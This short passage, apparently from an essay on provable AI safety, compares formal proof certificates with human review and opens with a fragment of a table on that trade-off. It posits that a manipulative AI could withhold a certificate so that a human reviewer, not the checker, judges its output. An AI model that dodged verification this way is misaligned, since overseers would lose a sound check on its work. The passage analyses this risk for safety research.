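| Ask a person when no certificate exists | Tasks that the person can judge | Human error, and accepted outputs with weak specifications |

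For ordinary software, proving a few important properties and reviewing the rest is probably the best compromise, because most faults are accidental and a person can often find them. This approach is much less suitable for the AI systems that worry Tegmark and Omohundro. An AI system that could manipulate people might withhold a certificate so that a human reviewer, instead of the checker, would decide whether to accept its output.
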